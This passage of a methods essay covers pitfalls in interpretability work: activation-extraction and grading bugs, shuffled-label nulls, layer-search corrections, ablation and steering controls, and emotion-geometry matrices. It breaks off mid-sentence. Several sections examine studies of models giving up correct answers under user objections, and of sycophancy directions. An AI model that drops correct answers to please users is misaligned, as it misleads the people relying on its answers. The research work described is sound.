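The first token of a text often has much larger activations than the rest, which matters when a script averages over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose the first token's activation has length 1,000 and the others have length 10. The first token then adds a vector of length 50 to the average in a 20-token prompt, and one of length 40 in a 25-token prompt.

The start token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its activation is the same in every prompt. If that activation has a norm of 1,000, and one class has 20-token prompts while the other has 25-token prompts, averaging over all tokens adds a vector of norm 10 (1,000/20 − 1,000/25) to the difference of means. This vector reflects only prompt length. Plotting activation norm by token position reveals the problem, and leaving the first token out of the average fixes it.

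Reading the wrong token can also make a real effect look weaker. *Confidence Without Cause* trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's activations to predict whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The AUROC was 0.760 at the last prompt token and 0.617 at the irrelevant detail.

If every prompt ends with the same template marker, hidden_states[0] at that token is the same vector for every prompt, so the difference of means from a script that reads the last prompt token should be exactly zero. If it isn't, the script is reading a different token or a later layer. This test works for Qwen, Llama and Pythia because they don't add position information to the embedding.

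One result in *Confidence Without Cause* looks odd by this test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best AUROC was 0.702 at layer 0, which the paper describes as the token embeddings before any processing. If every prompt ended in the same token, the final-token embeddings would be identical and couldn't predict anything. Either the prompts ended in different tokens, or layer 0 was the output of the first block. The paper bases no claim about Llama on this result.

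### Storage

Scripts often sort prompts by length to reduce padding. If they don't restore the original order, each vector gets another prompt's label and the AUROC falls to about 0.5, which looks like a genuine null result. Saving a prompt identifier with every vector prevents this. Recomputing ten randomly chosen vectors from their identifiers and comparing them with the saved ones checks the pairing.

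File size is another easy check. In PyTorch, a slice shares memory with the tensor it came from, so saving the slice can write the whole tensor to disk unless the script copies the slice first. Without the copy, a script that keeps one token from each 200-token prompt could produce a file 200 times the expected size.

### Tests with known answers

Steering at zero strength should leave the output unchanged. *Confidence Without Cause* included a zero-strength run when it added a direction to Qwen2.5-7B on 30 groups of problems that had been stable without it. No group crossed the instability threshold at strengths 0, 0.25 or 0.5, so counting crossings was too coarse to show that zero strength had no effect. Comparing log-probabilities directly is a better test.

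A hook that never runs also passes the zero-strength test, so the script should then add a known vector at one token and check that a second reading at the same point equals the original activation plus that vector. The hook that takes the second reading must run after the one that adds the vector, or it will read the old value. Activations at earlier tokens should stay the same at every layer, because these models pass information only forward through the text.

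Patching in an activation from another prompt should change the model's output. *Confidence Without Cause* required this before its main experiments, and its test patches changed a logit by 30.55 in Qwen2.5-7B and 25.72 in Llama-3.1-8B. Changes that large show that the patched values affect the output, but a patch at the wrong token could also cause them.

A stricter test is to copy the last token's activation after the final block in prompt B to the same place in prompt A. The model should then give prompt B's next-token probabilities, because nothing after that point uses the other tokens.

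Repeated runs should also match. The original run is worth repeating after steering, because a hook left in place will still change the output. Moving to new hardware or rewriting the code requires a broader check. Before their larger study, Aamir and Bin Adil reran their earlier experiment with the new code. The model switched to a wrong answer in 42.2% of cases, within the earlier confidence interval of 36.2% to 47.3%. Comparing against such a wide interval would miss a small error, but they also compared directions computed on a CPU and a GPU and found a cosine similarity of 1.0000.

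A third check failed because the program they used for ordinary generation and the one that supported hooks often gave different replies, even when both always chose the highest-scoring token. They therefore generated both sides of every causal comparison with the same program.

### Errors in labels and analysis

Activations are of little use if their labels are wrong, even when the code extracts them correctly. In the pilot for their first study, Aamir and Bin Adil had a language model grade 200 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B. It graded 190 as CORRECT, 10 as RETRACTED and none as INCORRECT, and accuracy on the initial questions came out at 100%. They knew this was impossible because they had already read replies with wrong answers.

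The fault was in the code that read the grades. It checked each grade for the word CORRECT before checking for INCORRECT, which contains CORRECT, so it read INCORRECT grades as CORRECT. Matching whole words fixed the bug. The replies had been saved, so only the grading had to be repeated. A weak pilot model helps to expose this kind of bug, since a perfect score from a 1.5B model is far more suspicious than one from a frontier model.

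In their second study, the significance threshold varied by up to 0.02 between runs, even though the code used a fixed random seed. The code set the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the labels within each question, but it stored the questions in a Python set, which can return its items in a different order each time the program starts. The same random numbers therefore went to different questions. Sorting the questions first made the threshold repeatable.

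A shift of 0.02 could have changed whether the score looked better than chance in two of the eight models. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.678 against a threshold of 0.686, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.569 against a threshold of 0.559. Neither could have counted as a usable direction, because that also required an AUROC of 0.70. Running the analysis twice in the same notebook session might not reveal the problem, because the order can stay fixed until Python restarts.

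### A short checklist

These checks are best done in order, before running a positive control:

1. Decode the first and last five tokens of several prompts, and count the start tokens.
2. Run prompts alone and in a mixed batch, and compare their vectors.
3. Compare next-token log-probabilities with the plain Hugging Face model.
4. Compare the chosen layer with the matching hidden_states entry and its two neighbours.
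5. Count infinite and NaN values at every layer.
6. Steer at zero strength, read back an added vector and patch the last block.
7. Remove all hooks and confirm that the original output returns.
8. Recompute a few saved vectors from their prompt identifiers.
9. Read a sample of replies beside their labels, and look for impossible totals.
10. Restart Python and repeat the analysis.

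## Testing whether an extracted direction is real

A difference of means always gives a vector, even when the two classes don't differ, so code that reads the right activations can still return a meaningless direction. In Aamir and Bin Adil's study of capitulation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the simplest analysis seemed to find a direction in both models, but the direction disappeared under stricter tests.

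Each model answered trivia questions, and a scripted user then objected with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a report that other people disagreed. One question with one objection makes an episode. When the first answer was correct, the episode counted as a flip if the model switched to a wrong answer and as a hold if it kept the right one. The activations came from every layer at the last prompt token, just before the second answer. Half of the questions were used to compute directions, and the rest were reserved for causal tests.

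### Comparing flips and holds on the same question

Some questions produce more flips than others, so the difference between the average flip and the average hold may partly reflect the topic. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks topic and the second tracks capitulation. An astronomy question gives three flips at (10, 1) and one hold at (10, 0), while a geography question gives one flip at (0, 1) and three holds at (0, 0). The average flip is (7.5, 1) and the average hold is (2.5, 0), so the difference, (5, 1), points mostly along the topic coordinate.

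Subtracting within each question gives (0, 1) both times. Aamir and Bin Adil used a matched contrast, which is the average of these per-question differences. It can only include questions with at least one flip and one hold, which left 48 of 90 questions for Qwen and 40 of 84 for Llama.

Matching by question still leaves the objection's wording as a confound. Each question was paired with each objection once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different objections. "Are you sure?" caused more flips in Qwen than the other objections, so a direction that only detected this objection would separate the classes slightly. Ranking Qwen's episodes only by how often their objection caused flips gives an AUROC of about 0.56, calculated from the paper's published counts. The best score from the activations was slightly higher, at 0.582.

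In their later study, Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge this problem and test for it by computing a separate direction for each type of objection. All 46 cosines between these directions were positive, which suggests the directions share something beyond the wording. Using several paraphrases of the same objection on each question would address the problem more directly, because a flip and a hold could then share both the question and the objection type.

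### Testing on held-out questions

The Qwen pilot had 52 episodes from 13 questions, with 26 flips and 26 holds. Its in-sample AUROC, measured on the same episodes used to compute the direction, reached 0.814. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer, which is suspicious because a real concept is usually easier to read at some layers than at others.

Leave-one-question-out testing computes the direction without any episodes from one question, scores that question's episodes, and repeats this for every question. Leaving out single episodes isn't enough, because episodes on the same question share most of their text and have very similar activations. The pilot's AUROC fell to 0.53 on held-out questions.

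The full run gave these results:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips / holds | 143 / 212 | 151 / 162 |
| Best layer | 5 | 10 |
| In-sample AUROC | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out AUROC | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled-label threshold | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Aamir and Bin Adil decided before the test that a usable direction must have a held-out AUROC of at least 0.70 and score above the shuffled-label threshold. Qwen met only the second condition, and Llama met neither.

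### Why random labels look separable

A short calculation, not in the paper, explains the high in-sample scores. Suppose the labels are unrelated to the activations. The classes have *n*A and *n*B episodes and share a covariance matrix Σ, whose trace, tr Σ, is the total variance.

1. Each class mean contains sampling error, so the difference of means, δ, is not zero. Its expected squared length is tr(Σ) × (1/*n*A + 1/*n*B).
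2. If each episode's score is its dot product with δ, the gap between the two classes' average in-sample scores equals that squared length.
3. The variance of the scores within a class is about tr(Σ²) × (1/*n*A + 1/*n*B).
4. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives √(D(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)), where D = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²).
5. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

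The in-sample AUROC from random labels is therefore about

Φ(√(D(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)/2)).

D is the effective number of dimensions. Four uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance give D = 4, but variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because one coordinate has most of the variance.

At the layer selected for Qwen, the pilot's in-sample AUROC was 0.79 with 26 episodes in each class, which implies a D of about 17. With that D, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.62 for 143 flips and 212 holds, which matches the value the paper reports. Sampling error alone can therefore account for nearly all of the apparent separation.

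The calculation assumes independent episodes, normally distributed scores, equal covariance in both classes and squared lengths close to their expected values. Episodes on the same question aren't independent, and a matched contrast weights them differently from a plain difference of means. The fitted D may compensate for some of this error, and one correct prediction is a weak test. Llama's in-sample score implies a D of about 47, but the paper gives no second sample size to check it against. Computing D from the saved activations would be a better test.

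The table shows the in-sample AUROC that random labels would produce at each value of D.

| Episodes per class | D = 17 | D = 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 26 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

A small pilot can also miss a real direction, because sampling error makes the estimated direction less accurate. Let *m* be the true gap between the classes in standard deviations. If the variance is spread evenly over D dimensions, the expected held-out AUROC is roughly

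Φ(*m*²/√(2(*m*² + D(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)))).

With D = 17, a direction with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score about 0.61 in the pilot and 0.67 in the full run, so the pilot's 0.53 was only weak evidence against a usable direction. The full run is more informative, since a held-out score of 0.582 corresponds to a true AUROC of about 0.62.

### Shuffled labels and the positive control

To find out what chance alone produces, Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question and repeated the whole leave-one-question-out procedure. Shuffling within questions keeps the number of flips per question unchanged. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) likewise shuffles labels only within each protein, because moving them between proteins would make the null task easier and lower the threshold.

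The threshold was the mean of the shuffled scores plus two standard deviations, which for Qwen was 0.504 + 2 × 0.035 = 0.574. Qwen passed it by 0.008, which is less than the likely error in the threshold itself. The standard deviation was estimated from only 20 shuffles, so it has a typical error of about 16%, enough to move the threshold by about 0.01.

Running more shuffles can take little compute. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, uses ridge regression, a linear classifier whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. You only have to compute the matrix once per layer and data split, so the paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. A difference of means allows a similar shortcut, because each score is a weighted sum of dot products between activations, and shuffling changes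 only the weights.

The positive control's perfect score makes a serious bug unlikely, but it doesn't show that the code could find a subtle direction. Prompts with an objection differ greatly in length and format from prompts without one, and the control direction was already clear in the first few layers.

A truth direction would be a harder control. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested one in Qwen2.5-1.5B on 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and it reached a held-out AUROC of 0.938. The full stop matters because it gives both sentences the same last token. Without it, the embeddings alone, before any layer, gave an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models.

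Researchers can also create a control of known difficulty by adding a small vector to the activations of randomly chosen episodes, at a strength that should give an AUROC of 0.70. They can then check whether the code recovers the vector.

### Searching many layers and heads

Choosing the best of many layers raises the score even when the labels are meaningless, so the null distribution must include the same choice. Each repetition shuffles the labels, scores every layer and records the highest score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this approach to compare models across all pairs of layers, and traces it to work by Westfall and Young in 1993. Each repetition must use the same shuffle for every layer, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and shuffling them separately would lose the correlation between their scores.

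The capitulation study's layer test doesn't seem to meet this standard. Its null for Qwen has a mean of 0.504, but the highest of 28 chance scores should average noticeably more than 0.5, so the threshold probably describes a single layer.

Qwen passed narrowly, scoring 0.582 against the study's threshold of 0.574. If each layer's chance score is normally distributed with mean 0.504 and standard deviation 0.035, Qwen's score is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which would be significant for one layer chosen in advance. But if the 28 layers vary like four or more independent ones, the probability that at least one reaches 0.582 by chance is more than 5%. If all 28 were independent, the highest chance score would average 0.574, the same as the threshold.

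Vicidomini repeated the full layer search with shuffled labels. Across 29 sets of activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest chance score averaged 0.588, and its 95th percentile was 0.664. These figures show how far a layer search can raise chance scores in this model, but they can't serve as thresholds for capitulation because they come from a smaller sample and a different way of computing the direction.

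Qwen's score of 0.582 is therefore not convincing evidence of even a weak direction. The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because both models scored well below the 0.70 threshold. In the later study, which used more questions and varied the wording, the best layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B moved from 5 to 23. That would be surprising if the first study had found a real peak.

The later study did apply the correct null to attention heads, using 200 shuffles:

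| Model | Heads searched | Best head | 95th percentile of best chance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 |

Both heads scored higher than the best residual-stream direction in the same study, but neither beat chance after this correction.

Aamir and Bin Adil also required each head's score to exceed the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations, which proved to be a mistake. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best of 784 heads scored 0.840, above the corrected threshold of 0.821. It missed its own threshold of 0.924 because occasional extreme values in the shuffled scores had inflated the standard deviation. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend dropping the per-head threshold and using only the distribution of highest scores.

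Choosing one layer in advance avoids the problem. In a pilot, the researcher can use some questions to select the layer, then test only that layer on new questions.

Patterns in behaviour need the same caution, because a significant pattern in a pilot may not appear in the full run. In the Qwen pilot, the model dropped a correct answer without giving another in five episodes. All five followed the objection that other people disagreed (5 of 24 episodes, compared with 0 of 72 for the other objections, *p* < 0.001). That objection asked the model to "double-check", which was a plausible explanation. In the full run, only two of the nine cases followed that objection.

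A failed search is also evidence only about the positions and type of direction it tested. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, though steering worked best in a small number of attention heads. That study used different prompts and read different positions from the failed search, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

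### Checking that the model uses the direction

A direction can pass all the tests described so far without affecting the model's behaviour. In the first study, both directions failed, so Aamir and Bin Adil followed their plan and did no ablation. In the later study, they ablated a Qwen2.5-1.5B direction whose AUROC of 0.632 beat its shuffled-label threshold but missed the 0.70 bar. Ablation changed the flip rate from its baseline of 24.0% by −2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.9 to +2.1).

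They take this as evidence that a statistically significant direction may have no causal role, but the result is not decisive, because the interval also includes the 4.8-point reduction they found at 7B.

A steering test needs random vectors for comparison, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. They should have the same length as the steering vector and be applied at the same layer and tokens. Some should be orthogonal to the steering vector, so that they don't contain part of the direction under test.

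Ablation needs a different control, because a random direction usually carries little of the activations' variance, and removing it does almost nothing. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore also ablates random directions with about as much variance as the target. The target's variance needs checking too. In one pretrained model, the target direction carried no more variance than a typical random direction, so the near-zero effect of ablating it was uninformative.

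Even with these controls, ablating one direction may not remove the information. Suppose a model stores the same value twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* from the second. Performance falls if later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs *y*.

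Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models, the largest of which was Pythia-410M. In a transformer tracking how deeply brackets were nested, ablating the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, yet a newly trained probe still recovered the depth perfectly. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. This reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Training a new probe after ablation takes little compute and shows whether the information is still there, although a linear probe can't detect information stored nonlinearly.

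The effect should also be specific to the intended behaviour. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. The direction also made the model agree less often with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. In a capitulation study, steering might make the model keep its initial answer whether or not it is right. The first study provides a baseline for checking this. When the initial answer was wrong, an objection led to the correct answer in 12.5% of Qwen's episodes and 14.0% of Llama's. A useful intervention would reduce flips without reducing these corrections.

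### Different vectors with the same effect

Successful steering doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of a concept. If the output depends only on the first coordinate, adding (2, 0) has the same effect as adding (2, 5), even though the cosine similarity between them is only 0.37.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this argument. For weak steering, the change in the output is approximately a matrix *J* times the steering vector *v*. If *J* maps some nonzero vector *v*₀ to zero, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which one it uses. The argument requires a *v*₀ that works for every prompt. A real model may only have vectors with very small effects, in which case *v* and *v* + *v*₀ would be only approximately equivalent.

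Their experiments support the idea less strongly than they claim. They steered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B for five traits, such as politeness, and found that adding random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector barely changed the measured traits. But the added vectors had length 1, while the steering vectors apparently kept their original length, so the additions may have been too small to matter.

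A second test added orthogonal vectors as long as the steering vector, *v*. In Qwen, these moved the next-token logits by 41 to 118 units, about as much as steering did (44 to 113). Venkatesh and Kurapath instead cite the finding that the outputs for *v* and for *v* plus an orthogonal vector differed by 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as the outputs for *v* and for a random vector. Geometry predicts a ratio of about 0.71 even if every direction matters equally, because the first two vectors are separated by the length of *v* and the second two by about √2 times that. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence because they are all below 0.71.

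In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used seven types of prompt to compute steering vectors for Llama 2 7B. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A low cosine similarity between two extractions therefore doesn't mean that either has failed, so their effects need comparing too.

### Predicting which directions will steer

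Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that a signal-to-noise ratio helps predict which concepts steer well. The ratio is the squared length of the difference of means divided by the sum of the two within-class variances. In the film-review example, the squared length is 9 and the variances are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 9 / (1 + 2) = 3.

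Steerability here means the rate at which a model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. Across six models from 3B to 14B and 38 multiple-choice datasets, its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76, and still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction.

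Part of this correlation may be automatic, because the steering vectors were multiples of the original difference of means, and a longer vector gives a stronger push. But vector length can't explain all of it. On the personality datasets, squared length alone had correlations of only 0.12 and −0.03 with steerability in the 3B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.65 and 0.70 for the full ratio. In Qwen3-4B, however, squared length was the better predictor, at 0.67 against 0.58.

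For a 0.5B or 1B pilot, the ratio is a reasonable way to decide which concepts to steer first, though Bhattarai and Alhanai tested no model smaller than 3B. It also needs a correction for sample size, because having fewer episodes can make a concept look easier to steer. By the same reasoning as in the AUROC calculation, random labels produce a ratio of about (1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)/2, which is 0.038 with 26 episodes per class but 0.006 with 143 in one class and 212 in the other.

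A high ratio doesn't guarantee control over free-form answers either, since these experiments measured only preferences between multiple-choice options.

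## Measuring how a set of concepts is arranged

A steering test covers one direction at a time. To find out whether a model represents guilt as closer to sadness than to anger, a researcher has to extract a vector for each concept and compare the distances between them.

Most recent work of this kind is about emotions and follows a study from Anthropic. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction along which the vectors varied most correlated with valence, or how pleasant people rate each emotion, at 0.81. The second correlated with arousal, or how activated the emotion is, at 0.66. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 at 2B,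 9B and 27B.

### From activations to a matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run several texts about each concept and average their activations at one layer.
2. Subtract a baseline from every average. Centring uses the average over all the concepts as the baseline.
3. Choose the layer.
4. Compute the distance between every pair of centred vectors, usually 1 minus their cosine. This gives 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. The table of distances is the dissimilarity matrix.
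5. Rank the pairs from closest to furthest in each model and correlate the two rankings (Spearman's ρ).

Suppose model A has a width of two, model B has a width of three, and they produce these averages for four emotions:

| Emotion | Model A | Centred | Model B | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (13, 6) | (3, 1) | (12, 7, 10) | (2, 1, 2) |
| calm | (12, 3) | (2, −2) | (12, 4, 9) | (2, −2, 1) |
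| sad | (8, 4) | (−2, −1) | (9, 4, 6) | (−1, −2, −2) |
| angry | (7, 7) | (−3, 2) | (7, 9, 7) | (−3, 3, −1) |

The baselines are (10, 5) and (10, 6, 8). In model A, happy and sad have a cosine of almost exactly 1 before centring, because both vectors contain the same large offset. After centring, their cosine is −7/√50, or −0.99, so their distance is 1.99.

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank | Distance in B | Rank |
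|---|---|---|---|---|
| sad, angry | 0.50 | 1 | 1.08 | 3 |
| happy, calm | 0.55 | 2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| calm, sad | 1.32 | 3 | 1.00 | 2 |
| happy, angry | 1.61 | 4 | 1.38 | 4 |
| calm, angry | 1.98 | 5 | 1.99 | 6 |
| happy, sad | 1.99 | 6 | 1.89 | 5 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8/(6 × 35) = 0.77.

Four concepts are too few to show that the two models agree, even with a ρ of 0.77. The usual *p*-value for a correlation assumes independent entries, but moving "happy" changes three of the six distances. A valid test is to relabel the concepts in one model in every possible way and recompute ρ each time. Of the 24 possible labellings, three give 0.77 or more, so *p* = 0.125. Even a perfect match could not give a *p*-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. With 21 concepts, there are enough labellings that this limit doesn't matter.

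### Emotion matrices from 1B to 8B

Jihoon Jeong applied a simpler version of Anthropic's method to small models in two preprints from April 2026. For *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong ran the same short passages about 21 emotions through the base and chat versions of six models. Jeong averaged the last-token activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean of all 21 averages, and compared the 210 distances between pairs of emotions across models.

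| Model (base / chat) | Relative depth of chosen layer | Anisotropy | Matrix spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 35% / 58% | 0.997 / 0.982 | 0.333 / 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% / 54% | 0.830 / 0.848 | 0.127 / 0.130 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 54% / 46% | 0.854 / 0.808 | 0.123 / 0.118 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% / 39% | 0.649 / 0.627 | 0.104 / 0.103 |
| Mistral 7B | 41% / 41% | 0.532 / 0.491 | 0.097 / 0.093 |
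| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% / 38% | 0.642 / 0.680 | 0.096 / 0.106 |

Matrix spread is the standard deviation of the 210 entries.

The five chat models other than Gemma-3 1B agree well. Their ten pairwise correlations average 0.834 and range from 0.742 (Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.919 (the two Llama models). Except for Gemma, the base and chat versions of the same model correlate at 0.918 to 0.985. Gemma's chat version correlates with the other five chat models at only 0.527 to 0.625, and its base version correlates with every other model, including its own chat version, at 0.171 to 0.252.

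So the results agree for models from 1.5B to 8B but differ for the only model in the usual pilot range. Anyone planning a 1B pilot needs to know whether the cause is that model's size, its family or a fault in the measurement.

Models with similar matrices can behave differently. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave up a correct answer under repeated pressure in eight of ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in two of ten, yet their emotion matrices correlate at 0.813. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises downstream of the emotion representation, though the difference may have nothing to do with emotions. Either way, a researcher can't use a matching matrix to predict how the larger model will act.

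### What a neutral baseline does to opposites

Jeong's other preprint, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), studied 20 emotions and used a different baseline, subtracting the average activation on emotionally neutral text. With this baseline, no pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any model. The lowest values were 0.182 for loving and hostile in Mistral 7B and 0.322 for happy and sad in SmolLM2 1.7B. Jeong suggests that small models may represent individual emotions before they organise them from pleasant to unpleasant.

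The baseline alone could produce this pattern. Suppose neutral text in model A gives (10, −1). Subtracting it turns happy into (3, 7) and sad into (−2, 5). Both vectors now include the same step, (0, 6), from neutral to emotional text, which raises their cosine to 0.71 even though the centred vectors are almost exact opposites.

More generally, suppose every centred vector has length *r* and the shared step *s* is perpendicular to all of them. A pair with a centred cosine of *c* then has a cosine of

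*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*, where *q* = |*s*|²/(*r*² + |*s*|²).

When *q* is above one half, even perfect opposites (*c* = −1) have a positive cosine. When eight models read prewritten passages, each model's mean cosine over all pairs of emotions was between 0.596 and 0.668, which implies a *q* of about 0.62 to 0.68. At those values of *q*, no pair can have a cosine below about 0.2, however the emotions are arranged.

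The two lowest cosines probably come from vectors Jeong extracted while the models wrote stories, which had lower mean cosines. Undoing the effect with the same formula gives negative centred cosines, about −0.53 for loving and hostile in Mistral and −0.11 for happy and sad in SmolLM2. These are rough estimates because real vectors differ in length. Centring the saved vectors would give the exact values.

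Emotion vectors would tend to have positive cosines with each other even if the labels were meaningless. If the emotional and neutral passages were all drawn at random from one pool, each emotion vector would be one random average minus the neutral average. Because any two vectors subtract the same neutral average, their expected cosine is about 0.5 when every average covers the same number of passages. Jeong used three passages for each emotion and three neutral ones, so the observed cosines of 0.60 to 0.67 are not far from what arbitrary labels would give.

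Jeong compares the mean cosines with each model's anisotropy and takes the gap between them as evidence of structure specific to emotions. In SmolLM2, the mean cosine was 0.357 and the anisotropy was 0.808. But Jeong measured anisotropy on activations with nothing subtracted, and subtracting almost any typical activation would produce a similar gap. The mean cosine also doesn't distinguish the oddest model in the set, Gemma-3 1B base, which scored 0.598, from Mistral 7B base, which scored 0.597.

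Centring avoids the shared step but makes every vector depend on the full list of concepts. For example, adding ten unpleasant emotions to the list moves the average towards them and changes every distance. Two matrices are therefore comparable only if the researcher used the same concepts in both models.

### Choosing the layer

For the twelve-model comparison, Jeong tried every layer and kept the one where the centred emotion vectors had the lowest mean pairwise cosine. This is meant to find the layer that separates the emotions best, but centring leaves the measure little room to vary:

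1. Scale each of the *k* centred vectors to length 1, and call the mean cosine between pairs *m*.
2. The squared length of their sum is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*m*.
3. A squared length can't be negative, so *m* is at least −1/(*k* − 1).
4. Centred vectors add up to zero before scaling. If they all have the same length, they still add up to zero afterwards, and *m* equals this minimum exactly.

The minimum is −0.05 for 21 emotions and −0.33 for the four emotions in the worked example. Models A and B score −0.33 and −0.32 on those four, even though their arrangements differ. A layer of pure noise would score about the same, provided the noise vectors had similar lengths.

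The rule is useful for avoiding layers where one emotion's vector is far longer than the rest. In those layers, centring makes all the other vectors point away from the long one, which raises the mean cosine. Among ordinary layers, though, the choice may depend on tiny differences in vector length.

Jeong treats the depth of the chosen layer as a property of the model family, because it is about 54% in both Qwen models and 38% to 39% in all four Llama models. That could be right, but the base and chat versions of one model have very similar activations, so even an arbitrary rule would tend to select the same layer in both.

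An earlier layer search in SmolLM2 1.7B used the neutral baseline, which lets the mean cosine vary. The mean cosine was 0.960 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.357 at the middle, 0.407 at three quarters and 0.930 at the end. Jeong says this U-shape holds across architectures from 124M to 3B parameters, but reports the search only for SmolLM2.

Fixing a relative depth in advance removes the search over layers, but the choice of layer is still partly arbitrary. Hollowell followed Anthropic in reading about two thirds of the way through each model. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, that depth is 17.33, which rounds to layer 17. The correlation between the base model's second component and human arousal ratings was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. With the 2B model read at layer 17, the correlation appeared to rise by 0.168 between 2B and 27B, but with it read at layer 18, the rise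 was only 0.012.

Layers at the same relative depth may not be at the same stage of processing either. Hollowell compared each layer's similarity table with the one at two-thirds depth. The tables began to agree closely about a quarter of the way through the 2B and 9B models, but only halfway through the 27B models. A researcher who chose 38% depth on a 2B model and reused it on a 27B model would be reading the larger model before its arrangement of concepts had stabilized.

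It is safer to report results for a band of layers, or to choose the layer by repeatability. To measure repeatability, the researcher splits the passages for each concept in half, builds a matrix from each half, and picks the layer where the two matrices agree best. The researcher then needs fresh passages to compare models.

### What matrix spread measures

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* defines high matrix spread as a sign that a model differentiates emotions well, and low spread combined with high anisotropy as a sign of an immature representation. It then presents Gemma-3 1B base as an example of the latter, but this model has the highest spread of the twelve, at 0.333. Spread also falls with model size (ρ = −0.89).

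The problem is how spread is defined. A spread of zero would mean that every pair of emotions was equally far apart. For example, four emotions at the corners of a regular tetrahedron have a spread of zero because every pair has a cosine of −1/3. A high spread means that some pairs are close together and others nearly opposite, as happens when the emotions differ along only a few directions.

Spread can be converted into an effective number of directions, the same quantity that appeared as D in the calculation for random labels. For *k* vectors with mean cosine *m* and spread σ, it is

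*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)(σ² + *m*²)).

If *m* is close to its minimum of −0.05, the emotions are spread over about 6 directions in Gemma-3 1B base, 13 in its chat version, 15 in Qwen2.5 1.5B base and 17 in the chat version of Mistral 7B, out of a maximum of 20. Under this assumption, the larger models spread the emotions over more directions.

Hollowell found a trend in the same direction within one model family. The effective number rose from 6.9 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B to 7.3 at 9B and 8.4 at 27B. The first component's share of the variance fell from 31.6% to 26.7%, the opposite of what Hollowell had predicted.

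Hollowell's 171 emotions occupy about 7 or 8 directions, yet Jeong's 21 emotions occupy 13 to 17 in every model except Gemma-3 1B base. Differences in the models, token positions and cleaning could explain some of this gap, but sampling noise is also a likely cause. Hollowell averaged 1,200 stories for each emotion, and Jeong only a handful of passages. With so few passages, much of each average reflects what they happened to be about, and these accidental differences point in many directions. They would lower the spread and make the emotions look more evenly separated than they are.

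### Why rescaling a matrix can't help

Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by adjusting each model's matrix, subtracting a constant that depended on its anisotropy and dividing by its spread. This can't change the correlation between two matrices. Let *x* and *y* stand for matching entries in them, and let

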